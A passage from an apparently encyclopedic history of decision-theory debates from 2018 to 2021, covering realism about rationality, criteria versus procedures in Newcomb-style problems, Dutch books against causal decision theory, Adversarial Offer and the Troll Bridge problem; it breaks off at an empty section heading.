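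Shah agreed that nobody had a crisp definition of logical similarity, but would have been shocked if the intuitive idea were irrelevant to good decisions. He thought the missing definition was a problem for programming FDT into an AI or stating a theory that defines the correct action in principle, but that people could still use FDT to think more clearly about how to reason. This is a reasonable defence of the family of theories, but it concedes MacAskill's point about the specification. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) defends FDT but grants that the critics were right about impossible suppositions and the undefined identity of algorithms.

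## The dispute over whether one correct decision theory exists, 2018 to 2020

Schwarz and MacAskill argued that FDT is false, and its defenders replied that it is right. Both sides assumed that a theory of rational choice can be true or false. From 2018, other writers questioned this. Some doubted that rationality is tidy enough to have an exact theory, and some doubted that any fact makes one theory the right one. These doubts are independent, because there could be a fact in every case about what is rational even if no short formula captures them all, and there could be several exact formulas but no fact that makes one of them correct.

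### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described a mindset he called realism about rationality. He compared the concepts of momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. Physicists can write precise equations for momentum and prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness constantly, but they cannot write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought no such equation existed, because an organism's fitness depends on practically its whole body, genome and environment, and a full definition would have to describe all of these.

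A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects reasoning and intelligence to be like momentum. Ngo listed ideas that come naturally to such a person, including that there is an "ideal" decision theory and that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they never lead to harm. He doubted these ideas, mainly because intelligence is messy in humans, animals and neural networks, but he did not call all of them false. A friend had told him that if he were scaled up to a far greater intelligence, a contradiction in his moral views would break his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork, and that there might be no canonical way to scale him up.

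If choice is like momentum, there is an equation that accounts for logical counterfactuals, but nobody has found it yet. There may be no such equation if choice is like fitness, and working out what depends on an agent's choice may then always take detailed knowledge of the case.

Some commenters thought fitness was a poor example for Ngo to use, since population geneticists do have a mathematical theory of it. Another commenter came to agree with Ngo by thinking about algorithms. The simple way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and one that takes about n^2.4 is far more complicated, so a better reasoner need not have a simpler description. Someone pointed out in reply that a simple method is enough if the number of steps only needs to stay below some fixed power of n. By the same reasoning, there could be a simple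 theory of how to choose reasonably well but no simple theory of how to choose best.

Abram Demski of MIRI later reviewed Ngo's post and disliked it. Demski thought MIRI's view of rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that little depended on the difference. Biologists study fitness without first settling how real it is. The theory of evolution explains a great deal about organisms without giving an equation for each one's fitness, and Demski hoped for a similar theory of rational agents.

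One commenter replied that people can build complicated things on a concept only if it gives extremely precise predictions. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can forget about the machine code underneath, whereas a vaguer concept supports only conclusions close to it. Demski answered that confidence can also come from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely. Computer security works this way and seldom needs an exact model of the attacker.

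Ngo and Demski agreed on a good deal. Both were pessimistic that a theory of rationality would arrive in time to affect real AI systems, and Demski worked on one anyway because the alternatives looked even less promising. Ngo accepted that in his post he had confused understanding how a thing functions with understanding its nature. By 2020 he thought the core disagreement was about how much we can learn about the AI systems people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Someone can therefore believe in an ideal decision theory and still share Ngo's doubts about its relevance.

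### Whether any fact makes one theory better

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a LessWrong post from 2018, claims that no fact makes one decision theory better than another. On this view, a debate between CDT and EDT is more like a debate about which programming language is best than one about the chemical structure of benzene.

The natural objection is that the better theory is the one that leads to better outcomes. The post responds with the example of a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" agrees with CDT everywhere else, but here it recommends floating gently to the ground. Floating would have a much better outcome than falling, but this does not count in the theory's favor, because the person cannot float. The post treats Newcomb's problem as similar. If the prediction is reliable, the agent is physically unable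 to choose anything except what it does choose, yet we are supposed to treat both options as open. To compare theories, we then have to specify exactly what we are imagining, and there are several possibilities.

| What we imagine | What does better in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| A miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, after the prediction | Taking two boxes |
| No miracle happens, and we compare the agents who actually take one box with those who take two | Taking one box |
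| A miracle changes the agent's programming when it is first set, before the prediction | Being programmed to take one box |
| Programmers decide which kind of agent to write, before the prediction | Writing one that takes one box |

The post lists eight such comparisons. Some distinguish agents who merely act as a theory recommends from agents who apply it, which matters if a predictor punishes people for the theory they use. The appropriate comparison depends on whether we are choosing a rule for ourselves, programming an agent, or programming an agent that will program others. According to the post, once we have picked a comparison, the best theory follows from the definitions and there is nothing left to debate. The post presents this as a strong case, not a proof.

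The argument shows that "leads to better outcomes" is ambiguous, but it is less successful against someone who thinks a theory can be correct without making its followers richer, as many causal decision theorists do. They agree that people who take both boxes usually end up poorer, but still call the choice rational.

The comparison with floating is also weak, because someone who decides to float still falls, while someone who decides to take two boxes does take them. The decision determines how many boxes the person takes, even if something earlier determined the decision. One commenter similarly argued that a robot car's code determines what the car does and still affects the world outside it.

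Even a precise comparison can still leave something to debate. Suppose a predictor relies on a rough model of the agent, and we ask how the agent would have fared if its programmers had written it differently. We still need to know whether the rough model would have been different too. This is the same question about similar algorithms that FDT leaves open.

Another commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had the classical elements, metalworking, cooking and alchemy, each useful for something, and it might have seemed that no approach was best, but modern chemistry turned out to be far better than any of them. The commenter cited UDT and logical inductors as signs that decision theory still had similar discoveries ahead. Someone replied that the comparison worked for people who want to build useful agents, but doubted that most of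 the debate was about building them. In the replier's view, people were arguing over whether EDT gives them reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse, as if there were a fact about rationality that held regardless of what anyone was trying to build.

### The standard for a choice and the method for making it

In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader worried that academic experts seemed sceptical of MIRI's decision theories, and quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who was unsure whether the theories were a genuine competitor or only some intriguing ideas. Shlegeris had read Schwarz and MacAskill and found them unpersuasive. He was uneasy about disagreeing with experts, but a suggestion from Paul Christiano had partly reassured him.

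Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had discussed the subject with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in a conversation transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. He said that decision theories differ in two separate respects, whether they are causal or evidential and whether they are updateless. He considered the dispute about updatelessness largely semantic, because philosophers and AI researchers use words like "right" differently and find different questions interesting. But he said that causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses CDT, because doing so would have bad consequences.

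Christiano thought nearly everyone was fairly uncertain about the choice between causal and evidential theories, and he did not call that choice semantic. His argument therefore does not help resolve the problem of counterfactuals, because causal and evidential theories differ over how to work out what follows from an act.

Ben Garfinkel, who was sympathetic to CDT, replied to Shlegeris that he would not build a machine that always did what CDT recommends. To explain why, he distinguished, as MacAskill had, between a criterion of rightness, which is the standard that makes a choice rational, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Under the CDT criterion, a choice is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. The CDT procedure is an algorithm that makes only the choices this criterion approves. Garfinkel thought philosophers usually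 mean the criterion and AI safety researchers usually mean the procedure.

Suppose a programmer who accepts CDT as a criterion has to build a machine that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has not yet examined it. Building a machine that takes one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so CDT advises the programmer to build the one-boxing machine, as do EDT and UDT. CDT still implies that the machine chooses irrationally when it later leaves the $1,000 behind. Garfinkel thought the three theories would also agree about building twins that cooperate with each other. He was less sure about machines whose choices correlate with those of agents they cannot influence.

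In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Garfinkel uses an example to show how much a criterion can differ from a procedure. An agent facing a perfect predictor can have brain surgery beforehand that commits it to taking one box. CDT recommends the surgery, because the surgery causes the predictor to fill the box. Once the box is full, CDT recommends taking both boxes, which the surgery prevents. Every course of action open to the agent therefore violates CDT at some step. Causal decision theorists know about such cases and do not consider them refutations. Garfinkel concluded that it makes sense to ask how well an algorithm performs but not how well a normative claim performs, and that FDT's supporters had gained little ground among philosophers partly because they conflated the two.

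### Success as the standard

Rob Bensinger of MIRI rejected this division of labour, writing "as someone who thinks UDT/FDT is correct". He held that what makes a decision good in an AI and what makes it good in a brain are the same question. He compared this to arithmetic, whose rules are the same for people and calculators although the two use different methods. He also denied that MIRI was mainly interested in procedures, and said this was part of the reason the theory was named "functional" rather than "algorithmic". The theory is about which outputs an agent should produce, whatever steps it takes to produce them. This fits his 2018 statement that MIRI studied decision theory to clear up confusions about good reasoning.

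Bensinger placed MIRI's work in a tradition that the philosopher Preston Greene had recently defended in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). Greene thinks decision theorists should judge theories by their results, much as a pharmacist judges drugs, and stop trying to derive them from axioms. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, neither word is preferable and the players should pick at random, so they match half the time. Most real people say "heads" and therefore match more often. Greene agrees with Schelling that the best rule anyone can find is rational, however they arrived at it.

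Anyone running a thought experiment in decision theory has to choose what to vary. Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem from James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you $1,000. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. If the experimenter varies your act and holds your bank balance fixed, accepting always leaves you $1,000 richer. If the experimenter varies your decision theory and lets the psychologist predict each kind of person accurately, people whose theory tells them to refuse usually get the $1,000,000. This is also true if the psychologist tells you on Monday whether he has paid. In that version, people who follow CDT or EDT accept the $1,000 and tend to end up poor.

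Greene concludes that the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about whether to vary acts or theories, and that one can favour taking one box while still caring only about causes. This gives Bensinger a respectable standard for calling a theory correct, but it does not specify what else changes when the experimenter changes the theory. Garfinkel raised this difficulty using the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier for two copies, two cooperators get 2 each. If one of them had been created as a defector and the other had stayed the same, the defector would get 3, which favours defecting. If both had been created as defectors, each would get 1, which favours cooperating.

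A supporter of Greene can answer that exact copies have to change together, or they would no longer be copies. But most agents that reason alike are not exact copies, so the experimenter needs an account of how much one changes when the other does. A success-first standard therefore relies on counterfactuals about algorithms, so researchers cannot use it to show which of those counterfactuals are right.

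### Two principles that conflict

Garfinkel thought his argument with Bensinger came down to two attractive principles. The first, "don't make things worse", holds that it is never rational to make a choice that will definitely make things worse, and is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. The second, "don't be self-effacing", holds that a correct criterion should not imply that agents ought to avoid using the matching decision procedure.

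No criterion can satisfy both principles. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever you see in them, so the first principle requires it. But agents who always take one box do far better on average than agents who always take both. So if you can choose in advance what kind of agent to become, any criterion that satisfies the first principle implies that you should become one that violates it.

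Garfinkel set out the argument against CDT in steps.

1. Agents who use CDT as a procedure earn less over their lifetimes than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure earns them the most.
3. So agents should not use CDT as a procedure.
4. The correct criterion is not self-effacing.
5. So CDT is not the correct criterion.

Garfinkel accepted that CDT is self-effacing but saw no reason to accept step 4. Similarly, many philosophers think utilitarianism could be true even if people would do more good by not reasoning as utilitarians. Garfinkel found the first principle more compelling than the second, but admitted that he could only appeal to intuition.

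Bensinger replied that he didn't need step 4, and asked which procedure a believer in CDT would use. A causal agent that can rewrite itself adopts a rule known as son-of-CDT. It then takes account of predictions based on its new code, because the rewriting affects them, but not of predictions based on its old code, so it still pays the blackmailer who stole its original source code. This agent has given up "don't make things worse" and still earns less than an agent following FDT. Bensinger could not see what disagreement would remain if the believer in CDT recommended FDT as the procedure instead. The two sides would still disagree about single acts, because someone who accepts CDT as a criterion will say that a person who takes the box with the bomb in it chooses irrationally, even if that person is following the best procedure available.

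Bensinger suspected that the first principle appeals to people because they forget that they are deterministic processes. Suppose you resolve to take only one box, whatever you see in the two transparent boxes, and then find yourself in the 1% case where the box that should have held the million is empty. Taking the $1,000 feels like a gain without a penalty. But if you would take it, you never had the policy you thought you had, and the predictor will usually have foreseen that.

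Garfinkel replied that determinism counts equally against every theory. An agent bound to take two boxes could not have taken one, so if "could not have" rules out "should have", nobody should ever have acted differently. Bensinger denied that "could not have" rules out "should have", because agents consider options that an all-knowing observer would know are impossible, and these options seem open until the agent decides. This is not enough for the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which can prove things about its own choice while still deliberating that lead it to choose badly.

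Bensinger also said that agents should not aim at outcomes that the problem itself rules out, such as getting $1,001,000 from an infallible predictor. Vaniver, also of MIRI, pointed out that FDT needs a finer distinction. Getting $1,001,000 is impossible for any agent in that problem, while being left in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker is impossible only for an agent that has already reached the city, and FDT requires that agent to pay in order to avoid it. Bensinger agreed. The distinction clarifies which impossible outcomes matter in FDT, but Garfinkel can accept it and still think that a rational agent should ignore outcomes its own observations have ruled out.

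ESRogs, a commenter in the same thread, suggested that there might be no perfect criterion at all, and compared the conflict to the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that with three or more candidates, no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Garfinkel thought it more natural to drop one of the conditions. In Garfinkel's analogy, if you notice a contradiction in believing that a politician is both incompetent and successfully carrying out a cunning plan, you drop one of the beliefs rather than conclude that the politician doesn't exist. ESRogs replied that we have independent evidence that politicians exist, but none for a correct criterion of rightness.

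A longer comment under *Realism and Rationality* points out that Arrow's theorem does not make all voting systems equally good, but means that people have to say which conditions matter to them. Similarly, someone can prefer FDT to CDT for good reasons without thinking that either is the one true decision theory.

### What "FDT is correct" could mean

Garfinkel found it odd that many people in MIRI's circle argued about which decision theory was correct while calling themselves anti-realists, meaning that they denied there are facts about what anyone should do. If there are no such facts, no decision theory is correct. He compared them to atheists who eagerly follow debates about which god is the true one. He was not a committed realist himself, and found it mysterious what such facts could be and how anyone could know them.

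One way to settle the dispute is to define "should" in terms of success, so that the correct theory is by definition the one that wins. Garfinkel objected with the example of a man who cares only about pleasure and pain. The man can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure plus a lollipop. Without the lollipop, the expected pleasure would exactly balance the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value very slightly positive. One theorist says he should accept because the expected value is positive, and another says he should refuse because he will almost certainly be tortured for nothing. They agree on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If "should" meant "maximises expected value", the first theorist would be stating a tautology and the second a contradiction, but they seem to have a real disagreement.

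Bensinger responded by asking what could make a principle like "don't make things worse" true. He could understand it as a claim about what helps people get what they value, which he thought was false, or as a claim about what they value, which implied that they care more about feeling in control than about everything else they stand to lose. He was willing to wait for another explanation, but thought that if CDT was better than UDT, something had to make it better.

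These positions give the sentence "FDT is correct" different meanings.

| View | What the sentence means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what agents should do (the realism Garfinkel discusses) | A choice is rational only if FDT recommends it | A case such as Bomb, if the intuition against FDT's verdict is reliable |
| Success is the standard (Greene, Bensinger) | Agents who follow FDT get more of what they value than agents who follow any rival | A fair problem in which followers of a rival do better |
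| There are no such facts (*Decision Theory Anti-realism*) | FDT is a good rule for some stated purpose | Evidence that it serves the purpose badly |

The second meaning makes FDT's correctness depend on which problems count as fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no formal test for fairness. Vanessa Kosoy later argued that no theory can be best in every game. Bensinger's phrase "UDT/FDT" covers two distinct theories, so he is better read as endorsing a family of theories than an exact rule.

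An anti-realist about decision theory can still consider the problem of counterfactuals unsolved. One commenter on Ngo's post worked on the foundations of agency while doubting that there is a true decision theory, a true rationality or even a true notion of intelligence "out there in the world", and was still confused about something after giving these up. The five-and-ten problem shows why that is reasonable. In it, a program whose goal is to get money takes the $5 because it has proved something useless about the $10. A researcher can see that the program fails at its goal, and ask how to build one that reasons better about options it will not take, without assuming there is a fact about what it should do.

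An anti-realist cannot assume that the problem of counterfactuals has a single solution. Different purposes may call for different ways of supposing that a program returned something other than it did, and some writers soon proposed that counterfactuals depend on the agent doing the reasoning. But anyone who gives up the idea of a correct theory and compares theories only by how well they perform still has to say what would have happened if an agent had used another theory.

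## The Dutch book against causal counterfactuals and the Troll Bridge problem, 2019 to 2021

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In 2019 Abram Demski used one to argue that an agent's counterfactuals should agree with its conditional probabilities, whatever theory the counterfactuals come from. The same year, Demski wrote up the Troll Bridge problem, in which an agent that relies on conditional probabilities seems to make an absurd mistake.

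### One bet at two prices

Demski gave a first version of the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski, 2019) and a more rigorous one in 2020. In the later version, "CDT" covers any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, including logical ones, so the argument applies to FDT as well. It compares two expected utilities for an act a:

cdt(a) = E(U | do(a)), what the agent expects if it supposes counterfactually that it does a

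edt(a) = E(U | a), what the agent expects conditional on doing a

Suppose a predictor who is right 75% of the time has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she predicted you would not take. You can take one box, and you think you are equally likely to take either. Your choice cannot move the money, so on a causal view each box has an even chance of holding it, and cdt(left) is $50. But if you take the left box, it is 75% likely to be empty, so edt(left) is $25. A bookmaker can exploit this difference in two steps.

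1. Just before you choose, she sells you a bet for $2. If you take the left box and it is empty, she pays you $50. If you take the left box and find the $100, you pay her $50. If you take the right box, nobody pays anything.
2. As you choose, she offers to buy the bet back for $1.

Before the choice, you bet according to your ordinary probabilities. You have an even chance of taking the left box, in which case you expect to win 0.75 × $50 − 0.25 × $50 = $25. The bet is therefore worth $12.50 to you, so you buy it for $2. During the choice, you evaluate your options counterfactually. If you consider taking the left box, it seems as likely to be full as empty, so the bet is worth nothing. If you consider taking the right box, the bet is void. Either way, you prefer $1 to the bet, so you sell it for $1. You lose $1 overall, whichever box you take and whatever is in it.

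The same method works for any act a for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ. The bet pays the difference between cdt(a) and the actual payoff, with the sign chosen to favour someone who believes edt(a). The agent values the bet at P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| before the choice and at zero during it. An agent that always used conditional expectations would still value the bet at $25 when considering the left box, so it would not sell the bet for $1.

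You might refuse the first bet because you can foresee selling it back at a loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the bookmaker prevents this by making her second offer whether or not you accepted the first. If you turn down the first bet in the example above, you will later accept $1 to promise her the payments she would have owed you under that bet. Beforehand, you expect that promise to cost you $12.50, so it makes sense to pay $2 for the first bet, which cancels the promise and leaves you with a certain loss of $1.

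### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three assumptions.

- The agent gives the act a positive probability. Otherwise edt(a) is undefined and the bet is worthless.
- The bookmaker can attach bets to acts without changing how likely the acts are, or anything else about the problem.
- The bookmaker knows no more than the agent. She needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which the agent also knows.

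The assumption about positive probability is the easiest for a defender of CDT to reject. A causal agent that is certain it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem disagrees with EDT only about the value of taking one box, and a bookmaker can't profit from a bet on an act with zero probability. Demski replied that realistic agents are seldom certain what they will do. A logical inductor, for instance, usually can't predict which act its own calculations will favour. Demski added that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to agents who are uncertain, or who do not always follow it.

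One commenter considered an agent that gives an act positive probability only because it sometimes explores at random. When this agent acts deliberately, it takes the act it prefers and sells back a bet that would have been void anyway. When it explores, it does not choose whether to sell. The bookmaker therefore has no guaranteed profit. Demski accepted that this agent escapes the Dutch book but said that CDT still recommends the losing trades. This is a weaker criticism than the original, since no agent has to lose money.

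Diffractor, a LessWrong user, questioned whether bets leave the problem unchanged. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent would almost never go right unless a ray had damaged it, so edt(right) is about −1,010, while cdt(right) is −10. But if a bet is large enough to make going right the best option, going right no longer indicates damage. Demski proposed keeping the bets too small to change any choice. When another reader asked whether buying a bet could affect the later choice, Demski gave the same answer but admitted that it was not fully convincing. Demski suggested that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent controls, but did not know what those laws would be.

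Demski also answered the objection that you could reasonably change your mind about the bet once you know which box you are taking. He argued that considering an act is different from learning that you will do it. Even if you did learn something, you would sell the bet whatever you learned, and you shouldn't buy a bet you know you will want to get rid of.

Demski concluded only that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree for any act the agent might take, not that EDT is correct. This still severely restricts FDT, whose verdict in the smoking lesion problem relies on a graph that gives smoking a different value from its conditional expectation. A bookmaker could Dutch-book an agent that used this graph and was unsure whether it would smoke.

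The restriction also affects some versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor knows no more than the agent about what the agent will choose, the agent learns nothing new about the prediction from its own act, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. A logical theory must then also recommend both boxes or be exploitable, which Demski called unfortunate. He described the agreement of counterfactuals with conditionals as almost the most boring possible answer to how counterfactuals work. This answer leaves the hard cases, such as counterfactual mugging, to a theory of updatelessness.

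### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) made a related argument in the philosophical literature. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a case called Adversarial Offer. A seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

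Whichever box the buyer chooses contains the money only 25% of the time, so buying loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). EDT recommends buying neither box, as do theories such as FDT that favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

CDT recommends buying a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. On the causal calculation, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The buyer therefore pays $1 for it, even though after the purchase both the buyer and the seller believe the box is probably empty.

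Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that turns the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so paying $0.20 looks better. The buyer pays, even though they could have kept the $0.20 and bought nothing on Tuesday. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if they expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

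Demski's bookmaker can exploit any theory whose counterfactuals differ from its conditional expectations, but must attach bets to the agent's acts. Adversarial Offer is harder to dismiss because it involves a single ordinary purchase and no such bets. However, it is a problem only for theories that recommend buying a box, so it gives no reason to prefer EDT to FDT.

### How causal theorists can respond

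The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, so a causal theorist, who might argue that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, must rule out even that much accuracy. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. A causal buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, and the seller pays out about $0.95 on average for each dollar she receives. A buyer could make a profit by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the box that looks better, and the seller could remove the money if she saw the buyer take out a coin. The scheme may not even need a predictor. Demski asked for a general theorem in *When is CDT Dutch bookable*, and in a reply a commenter described a group of similar causal agents who bet on what most of them will do. They all estimate this in the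 same way, so they bet alike and keep losing to the house.

Another defence is that an agent's perspective naturally changes over time. Causal theorists already accept that it can be rational to commit to taking one box before the predictor examines you and to take both afterwards, because by then you can no longer influence the prediction. EDT has a similar inconsistency when both boxes are transparent, since seeing the contents removes the evidence your choice would have provided. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that neither change happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing new. The buyer's two judgements differ only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

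Others have tried modifying CDT to allow only choices that still look best once you expect to make them. None of the three options in Adversarial Offer passes this test. If you expect to buy one box, the other looks better, and if you expect to buy neither, both seem likely to contain money, so buying one looks better. An agent using a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy on Monday would refuse to pay the $0.20, because a policy of buying nothing costs nothing. This avoids the certain loss, but the agent would still buy a box, and lose money on average, if there were only Tuesday's sale.

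A more promising modification gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by the distribution on which it does worst. For each box, at least one distribution makes it probably empty, so the buyer declines both, and still takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Risk aversion can also lead the buyer to decline. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells had criticised CDT for recommending a gamble over a safe option in a similar case. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT recommends the gamble only if the agent is risk-neutral. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so the same reply can be made to their argument. But a buyer would have to be strongly risk-averse to turn down what looks like an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1.

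CDT can therefore survive Adversarial Offer, though not in its orthodox form. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes without knowing whether she has already woken and forgotten it. The paper argues that CDT fails because it lets outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the decision. FDT also gives weight to such outcomes, for example when it requires the hitchhiker to pay after reaching the city.

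### Troll Bridge

These arguments all favour conditional expectations, but Sam Eisenstat, who worked with Demski on these questions, had found a problem that favours the opposite view. Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019). An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth +10, and taking a worse route through the water is worth 0. A troll watches the bridge and will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The explosion is worth −10.

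In the simplest version, the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic about the payoff of each act, and takes the act with the highest provable payoff. It stays off the bridge unless it can prove that crossing has a higher payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, since the agent would then be relying on unsound logic. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

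1. Suppose the agent can prove P, and suppose that it crosses anyway.
2. Given its program, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to a better payoff, such as +10.
3. So arithmetic proves that crossing leads to −10 and that it leads to something else. Both can be true only if the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can verify this by following the program's steps. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
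5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if P is provable, P is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof. It can also prove that staying off the bridge is worth 0, so it does not cross.

This agent is reasonable not to cross. It acts only on proofs, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objected to its reason for staying away. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, although the bridge is safe if arithmetic is consistent, and it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

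### An agent that should be able to take a risk

The mistake is more serious for an agent that uses probabilities, because it should be able to accept a small risk. This agent is certain of everything it can prove and gives probability zero to everything it can refute. It then follows three rules:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(not cross) = 0, do not cross.
- Otherwise, take the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and do not cross if they are equal.

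The first two rules, known as the chicken rule, make the agent do the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. This prevents it from ever proving its own action, which protects EDT's formula from division by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross.

Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and that it crosses. The conditional expected utility of crossing is −10, which is less than 0, so the third rule cannot be why it crossed. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 without the initial supposition, so it never crosses.

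This result doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that its own logic is inconsistent. An agent that put this chance at 1% and weighed the risk in the ordinary way would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 from crossing. The agent in the proof would refuse to cross even if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion, because it has become certain that crossing would lead to one.

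Experience does not help either. An agent can make itself cross at random now and then, but the troll also counts random exploration as a bad reason to cross and blows up the bridge when it does. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 on each ordinary crossing, and then find the proof and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards and proves nothing can keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well.

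Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden defect would cause harm and also make the agent more likely to act in a certain way. The agent avoids the act because it would be evidence of the defect. In Troll Bridge the defect is an inconsistency in the agent's logic, which the agent cannot rule out.

### Is the agent wrong not to cross?

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sound, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and such a proof would mean that its logic was inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against it. Demski thought this was a bad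 way to evaluate a move, because the player should work out where it leads before deciding that only a poor player would make it.

After a long exchange, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect further mistakes from yourself after a move that looks foolish on other grounds, but not after one that looks foolish only because you expect those mistakes. Demski allowed that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sensibly, but thought the probabilistic agent was clearly reasoning in a circle. This view gets support from another commenter's point that someone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent should not use the same inference to decide whether to cross.

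The troll may also seem unfair. A commenter showed that if a "bad reason" includes crossing when there is a proof that crossing is bad, then agents that choose by counterfactuals also fail to cross. Demski replied that this definition assumes the point in dispute, which is whether such a proof should settle how an agent evaluates its acts. In the original problem, the troll punishes only behaviour that the decision theory's supporters would call a mistake. Demski did not rule out that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

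Removing the chicken rule would block the probabilistic proof, but the rule protects the agent from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls. Another option is to loosen the connection between proof and belief. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still give some probability to +10, its conditional expectation may stay above zero, and the proof fails. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) calls this approach interesting but unprincipled. An agent that doubts a proved sentence will accept losing bets against it, which is a reason to tighten the connection, and there is no general reason to leave it loose. An agent that improved its beliefs by tightening the connection would no longer be able to cross the bridge.

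### The dilemma

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for counterfactuals that can differ from conditional probabilities. An agent with such counterfactuals can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still estimate that it would get +10 if it crossed. It then crosses because it expects a good result, which is not a bad reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. "P is provable" therefore no longer implies "P is true", and Löb's theorem does not apply.

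But the agent would then value crossing at +10 counterfactually and −10 conditionally. Demski's bookmaker could charge the agent nearly 20 × P(cross) for a bet and buy the bet back for almost nothing. The agent could avoid this exploitation by adopting the conditional value, but it would then fail the Troll Bridge problem by refusing to cross.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other. The Dutch book requires the agent's counterfactual and conditional values to differ in a situation it actually faces, whereas the Troll Bridge proof concerns what the agent would do if it had proved P. If the agent would cross even then, the proof fails, and the agent may never have a reason to give crossing a conditional value of −10. In 2021, Demski proposed a way out, which was to look for counterfactuals that match conditional expectations in practice but are not calculated from them.

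## Proposals to treat counterfactuals as subjective, 2020 and 2021

Demski's proposal drops an assumption behind much of the earlier work, that there is one correct account of what would follow if an agent's program returned a different output. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, and Chris Leong, who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, had already questioned whether such an account exists.

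### A robot that reads its own code

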